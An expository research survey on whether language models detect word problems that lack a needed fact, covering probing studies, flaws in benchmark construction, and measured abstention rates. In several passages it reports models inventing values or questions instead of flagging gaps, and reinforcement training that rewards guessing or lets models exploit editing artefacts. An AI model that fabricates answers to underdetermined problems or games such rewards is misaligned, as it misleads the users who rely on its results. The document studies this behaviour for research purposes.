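Tracing means checking whether any path through a graph leads from the target to a quantity that nothing defines. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can follow such paths before it writes anything. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains this limit using circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. Such circuits can closely approximate a transformer that writes no chain of thought, but complexity theorists commonly conjecture that they can't decide whether two points in a graph are connected.

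The conjecture concerns graphs of unlimited size, whereas a school problem is tiny. A transformer also doesn't need another layer for each further step, because once one layer has worked out what lies a few steps from each quantity, the next can join those short paths into longer ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes that attention can triple the range at each layer, so three layers could cover 27 steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a suitably constructed transformer with d layers can decide connectivity in any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. For 36 layers, the depth of Qwen3-4B, that is 256 points.

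These results show what some set of weights could compute, but training may not produce those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* makes this point in its full title, which ends "But Only with the Right Data". In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a trained model learned to merge paths in this way. Its vector for each point in the graph stored the set of points reachable from that point. But transformers struggled on larger graphs regardless of model size, even when they could write out intermediate steps.

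The same paper suggests that models might reason in a similar way, with the vector for each fact storing what follows from it. In the theatre problem, a vector for the stalls might record that they depend on the circle and the balcony, and a later layer could check whether both have values. A token's hidden states can only use earlier tokens, so if the sentence about the stalls comes first, the model would have to assemble this record later, perhaps while reading the question.

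A method like this can also have a limited range. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that searches a graph for a goal and gives a neighbouring point a positive score exactly when the goal is within a set number of steps of that point. A tracer with the same limit would find a nearby gap but miss a more distant one.

### A model that works out dependencies before it writes

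Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a small language model works out dependencies before writing a solution. They generated word problems from random dependency graphs. Each sentence defined a quantity from up to four sources, which could be other quantities or a random number, and the sentences came in random order. They kept the arithmetic easy by working modulo 23.

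They then trained a 12-layer model with a slightly modified GPT-2 architecture from scratch on these problems. The training solutions computed only the quantities needed to answer the question. The model solved about 99% of new problems of the same difficulty and almost never computed an unnecessary quantity. This suggests that the model plans ahead, because even in the first line it has to choose a relevant quantity, which may be many steps from the target.

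Ye and colleagues looked for the plan by cutting the text off before the solution and appending the name of one quantity between two marker tokens. A linear probe used the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker to predict whether answering the question required that quantity. They froze the model except for a small trainable change to its input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a transformer with random weights and got much lower accuracy.

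The table gives the range of probe accuracies for problems at least as long as the longest in training. In the "new question" rows, a randomly chosen question replaces the original, which makes the problem less like those in training.

| Position of the question | Trained on up to 15 operations, tested on 15–23 | Trained on up to 21 operations, tested on 21–32 |
|---|---|---|
| After the problem | 94.7–99.8% | 95.5–99.6% |
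| After the problem, new question | 93.4–95.9% | 89.6–92.0% |
| Before the problem | 99.2–99.9% | 99.3–99.8% |
| Before the problem, new question | 98.1–98.5% | 96.1–97.2% |

The model even encoded dependencies that the question did not need. A second probe used the model's internal state, before the question appeared, to predict whether one named quantity depended on another, directly or through other quantities. Always guessing "no" would have been right 83% of the time, but the probe was about 99% accurate both on pairs with a dependency and on pairs without one, including pairs irrelevant to the eventual question.

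There is also some correlational evidence that the model relies on this information. When the model included an unnecessary quantity in an otherwise correct solution to a "new question" problem with the question at the end, the probe had wrongly marked that quantity as necessary in 51% to 83% of cases.

The number of layers also mattered. In a 20-layer model, early layers were good at identifying necessary quantities close to the target, while later layers could also identify more distant ones. A wide 4-layer model solved 27.3% of the problems that needed 32 operations, while a narrow 20-layer model about half its size solved 87.4%.

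None of the problems was underdetermined. Ye and colleagues made sure that every quantity in the finished graph had at least one source, so tracing back from the target always ended at given numbers. The experiment therefore covers only the first half of the check. The model learned which quantities the target depends on, but its training included no undefined quantities, so it would not have learned to treat them differently. If someone deleted the sentence defining a necessary quantity, the model might encode that the definition was missing, or it might make up a value.

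The probing method also leaves open when the model works out whether a quantity is necessary. The probe's input includes the quantity's name, which the model processes through all its layers before the probe reads the result. The model may work out whether the quantity is necessary only at that point, using what it has stored about the problem. High accuracy therefore shows that the frozen model can supply this information when given the name, before it writes a solution, but not that a complete list of necessary quantities, let alone a general signal that one is missing, is present at the last prompt token.

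### Do ordinary models plan or calculate first?

Ye and colleagues' model was trained only on these problems. General-purpose models may behave differently, and at least some don't finish the calculation before they start writing. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Each prompt included three worked examples with written steps. The researchers trained separate linear probes for each position and layer to predict each variable's value.

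Before the models began writing, the best probes for the final answer were only 18% to 26% accurate, compared with 93% to 100% during the written solution. Even for B, which takes a single addition, accuracy beforehand was between 29% and 67%. A linear probe could miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form, but the contrast is large. If a model hasn't carried out the calculation by the last prompt token, a signal of missing information there more likely comes from the problem's structure or wording than from a failed calculation.

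More recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested whether models could immediately answer questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. These questions require recalling facts from training, which may be harder than looking up a definition in the prompt, so the scores don't directly measure how far a model can trace dependencies.

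They do suggest a way to test where an early signal comes from. If a model detects a gap by tracing back from the target, it should do better when the missing fact is one step away than when it is six steps away, and deeper layers should detect more distant gaps. If the signal is equally strong at every distance, the model may well be responding to something simpler, such as a sentence that seems to be missing a number.

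## Making test problems by removing a fact

To vary the distance between the target and a gap, researchers need problems in which they know exactly what is missing. They usually start from a problem with one answer, remove a fact, and check that the remaining facts no longer determine the answer, which is the hardest part. They end up with a solvable problem and an underdetermined version of it.

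### Deleting a premise

Fan and colleagues define a missing-premise problem as one whose premises logically implied exactly one answer before a deletion but no longer do. Deleting a premise can't make a consistent problem inconsistent, because any solution to the full problem still satisfies the premises that remain. So if a deletion alone makes a problem unsolvable, the resulting problem is underdetermined.

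They used three methods, and only one deletes anything. Their simplest set has 50 formulas, such as ln(a + b), which a program assembled from random variables and operators. At least one variable in each formula has no assigned value.

Fan and colleagues made another set by shuffling the questions in SVAMP, a collection of elementary school math problems, and keeping 300 of the mismatched results after checking them by hand. In one, a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. This problem is underdetermined. Fan and colleagues describe such mismatches as logical inconsistencies, but no two facts in the story conflict. A reader can tell that the problem is underdetermined from the word "pencils", without following the numbers.

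They made the rest of their problems by deleting a premise from solvable ones. From GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, they took questions with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and had people discard any question that was still solvable, which left 582. For the harder MATH 500 set, they read every problem, chose 58 suitable ones, and deleted a premise from each. Of all their problems, only these two groups come with solvable originals, so only these can be used to measure the effect of a single missing fact.

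### Working from equations

A person who checks a word problem by reading it can overlook a route to the answer. In QuestBench, Li and colleagues reduce that risk by checking equations instead. Their school maths problems come from the part of a set called GSM-Plus in which each problem has one irrelevant fact added. They then proceed as follows:

1. Annotators solve the problem in words. If they find it ambiguous, or their answer differs from the recorded one, it is out.
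2. Annotators translate the problem into variables, equations and known values, and a program confirms that these give the right answer.
3. The researchers withhold one value that the target depends on, along with the irrelevant values.
4. Annotators delete the same facts from the wording.

The method records which value is missing, and supplying that value always determines the target. But the underdetermined version has also lost the irrelevant fact. Li and colleagues used the unmodified GSM-Plus originals when they tested models on solvable versions of these problems, so anyone who trained a classifier on those two groups would be comparing texts that differ by at least two facts.

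Their block-stacking puzzles include a comparison that word-problem sets usually lack. Every puzzle leaves part of the starting arrangement unknown. In some, the unknown part affects the shortest plan, so the solver has to ask about it. In others, the shortest plan is the same for every possible starting arrangement, so the correct response is that no question is needed. A detector that responds to any unknown, even one that doesn't affect the shortest plan, would get the second kind wrong.

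*TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) avoids translation by generating problems from equations. The generator gives one item a price and links every other item to an earlier one. In one example, a burger costs 14, three eggs cost 4 less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs 13 less than three eggs. An egg therefore costs 8 and a sandwich 11. The generator makes the sandwich's price underdetermined by deleting a link on the path from the burger to the sandwich, in this case the sentence about eggs and burgers.

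The remaining facts give s = 3e − 13, where s is the price of a sandwich and e the price of an egg. Raising e by 1 raises s by 3, so the facts don't fix s. The same argument works for a path of any length, because each remaining link relates two prices with non-zero coefficients. Changing one price therefore changes every price connected to it, including the target, so nobody has to check the label by hand.

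The generator also sets the number of steps between the target and the removed fact, from 1 to 7 in one of Ouyang's experiments. This control is needed to test whether an internal signal depends on that distance.

A model can spot the cut just by counting sentences and items. The full example also gives the price of a pie relative to a burger, so it has four price sentences for four items. The cut leaves three sentences for four items, and every cut problem is likewise one sentence short. A fairer test would also remove facts that aren't needed to find the target. If the example also gave the price of a milkshake relative to the pie, deleting the sentence about pies and burgers would leave four sentences for five items, but you could still work out that the sandwich costs 11.

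### Letting a model edit the problem

Competition problems are hard to translate into simple equations, and paying experts to rewrite hundreds of them is expensive. *ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models for most of the work, starting with 313 solvable problems that ranged from high-school exercises to olympiad questions. GPT-4o identified one to three necessary conditions in each problem, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the problem by removing one of them or adding a condition that contradicted it. GPT-4o then checked that only one condition had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 checked that the new problem was unsolvable.

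People with at least a master's degree in a technical subject reviewed the remaining problems. They accepted 537 of the 695 removals that had passed both models, rejecting 23%, and 565 of the 680 contradictions. Some of the rejected problems may have had more than one change, but others were what Xue and colleagues call false unsolvable cases, where the rewritten problem still has a solution that differs from the original. The final set has 1,102 unsolvable variants. The reviewers also judged that 302 of the 537 removals take step-by-step reasoning to spot, so researchers can test subtle gaps separately from obvious ones.

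Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used a similar approach in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* to build a set called SUM from about 40,000 competition problems. Two of them reviewed a random sample of 300 edits and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, against 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose o3-mini to produce the training problems, and people verified the 246 test problems. If the sample is typical, roughly one in eight training problems has the wrong label or a trivial flaw.

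One of their examples shows how much work a careful check can take. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, and the question is which number is gone. The answer is 7. The edited version doesn't say where the integers start. Since the remaining numbers must add up to a whole number, their count must be a multiple of 17, and trying each multiple gives exactly four solutions:

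| Integers on the board | Erased number | Sum of the rest | How many remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 37 | 602 | 17 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 | 1,204 | 34 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 | 1,806 | 51 |
| 1 to 69 | 7 | 2,408 | 68 |

Any two of these rows prove that the label is right. The paper's sample of a good response correctly declines to answer, but the reason it gives, that "infinitely many combinations" would fit, is wrong. Checking a response only against the label "unanswerable" would not reveal that mistake.

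### One label for several faults

SUM's five categories come from an earlier set, UMWP, which Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. Two annotators edited school problems to make them unanswerable, and an edited problem entered the set only if three volunteers all agreed that it was unanswerable. UMWP has 2,600 unanswerable questions and 2,600 answerable ones.

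| Category | Share of unanswerable questions | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information missing | 32% | Two players' scores depend on Eric's, which is not given | Underdetermined |
| Ambiguous key information | 49% | Jack received "some" emails in the morning | Underdetermined |
| Unrealistic conditions | 11% | Fitting triangles of zero height and width into a square | No sensible answer |
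| Unrelated object | 4% | Prices for oranges, then a question about apples | Underdetermined, or a slip of the pen |
| Question missing | 5% | The text ends with "How many?" | No target |

The email question makes clear what "some" refers to and leaves out only the number, so it isn't ambiguous in the sense used in QuestBench. Under that reading, up to 85% of the unanswerable questions could be underdetermined, including those about unrelated objects. The true share may be lower, because the category of ambiguous information also includes ranges and negations.

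The boundaries are even less clear in SUM. One example of an "unrealistic" edit takes a problem about a polynomial P with P(1) = P(4) = … = 1 and ends the list with P(3n − 1), although 3n − 1 never occurs in the sequence 1, 4, 7, …. A reader might call that a contradiction or a misprint, but it isn't a missing fact.

Unsolvable problems in ReliableMath either lack a condition or contain a contradiction, and 51% are contradictory. A classifier that always ranked contradictory problems above solvable ones, but did no better than chance on missing conditions, would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on the whole set (0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5). Xiros and colleagues used this set for their work on solvability, so their probe could score well without detecting underdetermined problems. Scoring the removals separately would help show whether it detects them, and training on removals alone would help more.

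### When the answer stays fixed

Deleting a fact that the original solution uses doesn't always make the problem underdetermined. Suppose the ticket problem also said that the average ticket sold for 6.80. If the total of 680 were deleted, a reader could recover it by multiplying 6.80 by 100, and the answer would still be 60.

A convention can also supply the missing value. Fan and colleagues tried to keep well-known constants out of their formulas, but one formula reduces to γ + Ξ, and γ is the standard symbol for a constant of about 0.577. The problem is still correctly labeled as underdetermined because Ξ is undefined. If γ had been the only letter, anyone who followed the convention could have solved it.

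Readers fill other gaps with default assumptions. In one of the GSM8K edits, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the task is to find its original price. The deleted sentence gave the discount. Without it, the problem is underdetermined if the reader assumes Kyle paid a reduced price, but the answer is $19.50 if the reader assumes he paid full price.

Problems labeled answerable can be mislabeled too. In SUM's example of a deleted fact, the original problem asks for a suitable number of words for a speech of 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words a minute. Any number from 4,500 to 6,750 fits the problem as printed, so the original doesn't have a unique answer either.

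Kamiński and colleagues audited their own test set and found out how common such errors can be. Each of its 504 conversations splits a task into separate facts, which the user reveals one per turn. The tasks are to solve school maths problems, write small Python functions, and write sentences from a data record. Each task has a list of essential facts. A conversation counts as underspecified until the user has revealed them all, and as answerable from then on.

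Eight annotators checked whether the label changed at the right turn. Each judged 59 conversations that no other annotator saw and 32 that all eight shared, for a total of 728 verdicts. They flagged 26.6% of the maths items and 23.0% of the code items, but only 0.4% of the data records. The flags pointed to the same defect, which was that the lists included facts that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway. In the ticket problem, one such fact would be "nobody got a refund". If the list included it, a conversation that had already given the prices, the number of tickets and the takings would still count as underspecified, though most people would by then have answered 60.

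Kamiński and colleagues repaired the lists with a model from a different family than the one that had generated the conversations. Its rules, set in advance, let it remove facts from a list but not add any. The repair could therefore make a conversation answerable earlier, but it couldn't correct a list that had left out an essential fact.

They also dropped 81 conversations, which left 423 with 1,661 labelled turns. Of the 81, 58 were maths conversations with a different fault. The question came last in these, so the final turn specified what to solve for and didn't necessarily supply a missing fact. Another 19 had flags that the repair could not account for, and 4 produced conflicts during the repair. The annotators were all among the paper's authors, so the audit was not independent, but it uncovered a defect throughout the set.

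The repaired set still has borderline cases. In one conversation, Maria bakes six trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each, which raises $108. The user mentions the donation last. Until then, the problem is labelled "underspecified", but someone who assumes that Maria sells every muffin would answer $144. Her phrase "the muffins I do sell" suggests that she keeps some back. Whether it is enough to rule out that assumption is a matter of judgement, so a model's internal signal could reasonably classify the problem as underspecified or not.

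### What the wording gives away

Even with perfect labels, a classifier might separate solvable from unsolvable problems by their wording. Deleting a sentence shortens the problem, usually removes a number, and may leave a phrase such as "the discount" with nothing to refer to. A model that edits the text may also leave traces of its own style. In SUM, a question about the angle between a clock's hands becomes "What is the previous angle?", which a teacher would be unlikely to write. Language models rewrote the unsolvable problems in both SUM and ReliableMath, while the solvable ones kept their published wording. To remove that difference, researchers could have the same model rephrase the solvable problems without changing their facts.

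The difference in wording between answerable and unanswerable questions is greater when people write the unanswerable ones separately, as in SelfAware and a similar set called KUQ. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set's word counts also did well on the other, so a second set with the same flaw is not an independent check.

Questions about supplied passages were built with a better method. Each question appears twice, once with all the paragraphs needed to answer it and once with a needed paragraph replaced by the most similar one that lacks the missing information. Both versions have the same question and a passage of about the same length.

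ReliableMath has about 3.5 unsolvable variants for each solvable problem, so a classifier that always answered "unsolvable" would be right 78% of the time. Variants of the same problem are also nearly identical. If some are in the training data and others are in the test data, the score partly reflects how the classifier handles familiar text. All versions of a problem should therefore be in the same dataset, either training or test.

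### Control edits for the ticket problem

A clean set needs minimal pairs and at least three controls: a version that loses an irrelevant fact, one that restores the essential fact somewhere else, and one that is inconsistent but otherwise matched. To apply them all, the ticket problem needs an irrelevant fact to lose:

> A theatre sold 100 tickets, adult tickets at 8 and child tickets at 5. The tickets brought in 680. The hall has 250 seats. How many adult tickets did the theatre sell?

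| Version | Edit | Numbers in the text | Adult tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 5 | 60 |
| Takings deleted | Delete "The tickets brought in 680." | 4 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| Takings replaced | "The bar brought in 680." | 5 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| Seats deleted | Delete "The hall has 250 seats." | 4 | 60 |
| Takings moved | Delete the takings sentence and end with "… did it sell to bring in 680?" | 5 | 60 |
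| Inconsistent | "The tickets brought in 900." | 5 | None |

A signal for missing information should appear only when the takings are absent or belong to the bar. The replaced version, in which they belong to the bar, forms the closest minimal pair with the complete problem, because the two differ by one word and have the same length and numbers. A classifier that counts numbers or sentences would miss the replaced version, and would also raise a false alarm when only the seats are removed.

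Moving the takings into the question exposes a classifier that only checks for a sentence missing from its usual place. This version and the one without the takings are identical up to the word "sell", so the model's hidden states are too. If the hidden states at that point indicate a missing fact, that signal should disappear once the 680 appears.

The inconsistent version shows whether a signal means that a fact is missing or just that the problem has no answer. Takings of 900 are easy to rule out because they are above the maximum of 800. Takings of 681 are less obviously impossible. They exceed the child-ticket minimum of 500 by 181, which is not a multiple of 3, so no whole number of adult tickets fits. A model that checks only which quantities it has been given would treat 681 like 680, while one that has started the arithmetic might not. Including both versions would help to distinguish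 these possibilities.

With these edits, a classifier that can parse the sentences might still succeed by counting equations and unknowns, because the problem has one equation for two unknowns whenever the answer is not fixed. The version with two stubs per ticket and the version with senior tickets rule out this shortcut, because counting gives the wrong verdict on both. Researchers would then need to repeat all the edits on many other problems, including some without numbers, so that a classifier can't succeed by learning patterns specific to theatre problems.

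## How models respond to underdetermined problems

Some of the strongest models of late 2026 reliably reject problems that have no answer, at least when the fault is a contradiction. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The versions in each pair differed in one value or assumption, which made the second physically impossible. The prompt gave no warning of this, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, rejected only 7, although it solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems of the same kind.

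These problems are inconsistent, so they give only indirect evidence about how models handle missing facts. A model has to work out what a beam can carry to see that a load is too heavy for it, whereas it could notice a missing fact without doing any arithmetic. But a missing fact is also easier to work around, because the model can assume a typical value without contradicting anything in the problem.

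Recent models have done much worse when information is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues found that closed and open-weight models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on answering questions from supplied passages. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.79 there when the passages lacked the answer but 0.34 when the question itself was underspecified. The second category also includes ambiguous and overly broad questions, so the 0.34 doesn't measure performance on missing facts alone.

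Models do better when it is obvious that information is missing. Anthropic tests its models on 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material 93.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 91.8%. A missing attachment is much easier to spot than a missing number in a word problem, where the remaining text still looks complete.

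The most detailed measurements on word problems with a deleted fact are of models released in 2024 and 2025. The abstention rates are probably out of date, but the comparisons between models and between prompts are still informative.

### The effect of reasoning training

Fan and colleagues deleted a condition from each of 582 GSM8K problems and gave the altered problems to 12 models. GPT-4o judged whether each reply identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information. The table shows eight of the models, with the average length of their replies in tokens.

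| Model | Reasoning model | Length, complete problems | Length, altered problems | Abstained on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
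| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o on the altered problems and abstained about a third as often. Results like this led Fan and colleagues to ask whether reasoning models are losing the ability to think critically. The results for the two Qwen models support that worry, because both started from the same model and the one trained on R1's reasoning abstained much less than the other.

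But o1 is also a reasoning model, and it abstained slightly more often than all five ordinary models in the study. Its lead over Gemini 1.5 is too small to mean much with 582 problems, but its lead over R1 is 39 percentage points. On the altered competition problems, o1 abstained on 30.8% and GPT-4o on 15.4%, though that set has only 58 problems. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to reduce abstention, and the details of the training seem to matter more than whether a model reasons at length. R1 also expressed doubt in its reasoning about whether the problem was solvable on 95.5% of the altered GSM8K problems, so a failure to notice the missing information can't fully explain its low abstention rate.

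Abstention rates also depend on how the problem was altered. R1 abstained on 84.3% of the stories with mismatched questions, and GPT-4o on 96.3%. R1 abstained on 6% of the formulas with undefined variables, and GPT-4o on 70%. An undefined variable is easy to notice, so R1's low rate on the formulas probably reflects a strong habit of producing an answer.

Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning without enough limits on response length encourages this habit, and that it spreads when developers train one model on another's output. To test the second idea, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 of R1's responses to the formulas. The model then wrote longer replies to GSM8K problems and abstained less often on the altered ones. Their explanation about length is consistent with the finding stated in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention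 on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, and larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. The datasets mix several reasons not to answer, so the average doesn't show how much of the decline comes from questions with missing facts.

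### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning on maths problems typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If every training problem has an answer, declining to answer always gets 0, while a guess occasionally gets 1. Training therefore pushes a model towards answering, whether or not it can recognise that a problem is underdetermined.

Song and colleagues found that reinforcement finetuning cut models' refusal rates by more than 80%. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from their SUM dataset, the models regained much of their appropriate refusal and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

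A small share of unanswerable problems in training can be enough to teach a model to decline them, because the model gets more reward if it can tell the two kinds apart. Suppose 10% of problems are unanswerable, the model can solve 60% of the rest, and it gets a reward of 1 for solving a problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Answering everything gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, declining everything gives 0.1, and declining only the unanswerable problems gives 0.64. But the reward doesn't specify how the model should tell them apart, so it could learn to recognise traces of the editing that made problems unanswerable. Song and colleagues also found that the improvement carried over to factual questions, where the likely obstacle is the model's lack of knowledge. This suggests that the model partly learned a more general willingness to decline.

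Gu and colleagues compared three ways to increase abstention. The first was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information before reasoning. The second was reinforcement learning on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, with a penalty for declining a complete one. The third, their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, also trains the model to write whether the question is answerable before it starts solving, and to stop if it isn't.

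| Method | Abstained, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Correct on complete questions | Abstained, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 21.1% | 97.5% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| Prompt | 65.8% | 94.0% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 96.1% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% | 88.5% | 86.8% |

The prompt worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, although it didn't change the model's weights. The models must already have had much of the ability to recognise these gaps, but they didn't use it by default. Every method increased abstention but also lowered accuracy on complete questions. Judge-Then-Solve lowered it the most, by 4 to 5 percentage points.

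### Choosing the missing fact

It is more useful for a model to identify what information is missing than to report only that something is. In QuestBench, Li and colleagues gave models a problem and a list of possible questions, and asked them to pick one whose answer would determine the unknown the problem asks for. For comparison, they ran a breadth-first search, which follows every path back from that unknown for a fixed number of steps.

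| Solver | School maths in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Search to depth 3 | 86.1% | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Search to depth 5 | 100% | 80.6% | 27.2% |
| Search to depth 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

The high scores in school maths are less impressive than they look because a maths problem offers only 3.5 choices of question on average, compared with 38 for a logic problem and 46 for a planning problem. A three-step search finds the right question in 86% of the maths problems. In logic, o1-preview did better than a three-step search but much worse than a five-step one.

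If models trace dependencies back from the target, they should do worse on problems that need a deeper search. Li and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when accuracy falls as depth grows. For o1-preview, the correlation between accuracy and depth was −0.23 in logic, 0.01 in planning and −0.03 in school maths. They conclude that models may use something like backward search for logic but probably not for planning.

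The logic result is only weak evidence of tracing, because accuracy also fell with the number of variables (correlation −0.27) and was more strongly correlated with the number of random guesses needed to hit a correct question (−0.41). In planning, the correlation with the number of guesses was −0.54, which suggests that o1-preview may have been guessing or checking options one at a time. An effect would be hard to see in school maths, because most problems there are only two or three steps deep. Since o1-preview reasons in writing before it answers, none of these correlations shows what it could trace in a single pass over the prompt.

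To test whether the models failed because the logic and planning problems were too hard, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. In planning, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the right question from 24.5% to 33.4%. In logic, it made almost no difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved a complete version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question for only 37.4% of them.

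This may not show that solving a problem and finding what information is missing are separate abilities, because the filter was lenient for logic problems. A complete logic problem has a true-or-false answer, and a model passed if it got any one of the complete versions right, so it could pass many of them by guessing. The planning filter was harder to pass by luck, and in planning the ability to solve the problem did help models find what was missing.

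Li and colleagues also tested whether models notice a gap without a list of questions to choose from. They mixed complete and underdetermined problems and told the models to give the answer or say "not sure". They scored the results with F1, which is high only if a model says "not sure" on most of the underdetermined problems and on few of the others. Randomly assigning "not sure" to the right proportion of the school maths problems would score 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36.8, although it had picked the right question from a list for 84.7% of the underdetermined ones. On the planning problems, it said "not sure" for 1.4%, although 41.8% were underdetermined.

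A list of questions makes the task easier partly because it hints that a fact may be missing. Examples can have a similar effect. With four worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score in school maths rose from 59.9 to 86.4. A low score without examples may therefore reflect uncertainty about when "not sure" is an acceptable reply, as well as a failure to detect that information is missing.

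Across models and problems, the ability to tell whether a fact was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to identify which one, at 0.26 in school maths and about 0.1 in logic and planning. A model could plausibly detect that a problem is incomplete without identifying what is missing. It could also find the missing fact when prompted to look for one, even if it had not detected beforehand that the problem was incomplete.

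### Asking instead of answering

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested whether five reasoning models would ask a clarifying question unprompted. This matches ordinary use, where nobody gives a model a list of such questions. They used DeepSeek-R1 to remove a premise or the question itself from problems in MATH 500 and Omni-MATH. One altered problem reads, "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?"

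When the prompt contained only a MATH 500 problem with a missing premise, the models asked for information 21% to 34% of the time. When the prompt also told them to ask if they needed to, they asked 49% to 56% of the time. They asked about complete problems at most 2.5% of the time, so the instruction didn't make them ask about everything.

These figures may understate how often the models recognised a gap. Huang and colleagues counted whether a model asked a question, so one that replied "the speed cannot be determined" without asking for the speed could count as a failure. When models failed on problems with missing premises, they had recognised the need to ask in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases where the researchers could inspect their reasoning.

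When a problem contained no question, the models usually made one up. Given only that a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute, a model might convert the speed to inches per second. When R1 was not instructed to ask, it requested the missing question in only 4% of the MATH 500 cases. It asked about missing premises five times as often, although a missing question should be easier to notice.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of both solving and asking. A version trained only on final replies asked questions about 78% of the MATH 500 problems with missing premises and solved 73% of the complete ones. A version also trained on the reasoning asked about 57% and solved 81%. The official Qwen3-8B, which had been trained much more extensively to reason, asked about 52% and solved 98%. Huang and colleagues call this a dilemma between solving and asking, but the models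 differ in too many ways to show that better solving causes less asking.

### Asking about the problem directly

Models recognise many more faults when their only task is to look for them. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected faulty science questions from students. About a quarter of the questions lack necessary information. The researchers presented 1,000 of them to models in three ways: alone, with a hint that the question might have a problem, and with a request to say whether it had one.

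| Model | Question alone | With a hint | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |

The last column is hard to interpret because every question in the test was faulty, so a model that always output "yes, there is a problem" would score 100%.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, avoided this weakness by including an equal number of valid designs. They gave Claude Opus 5 the specifications of 40 impossible beams and spinning disks, asked for a full set of results, and told it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value. It accepted 21 of the 40. When they asked only whether the stated load or speed was achievable, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 valid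 ones. Opus 5 could make the judgement, but when it also had to produce results, it often didn't act on it, or perhaps didn't make it.

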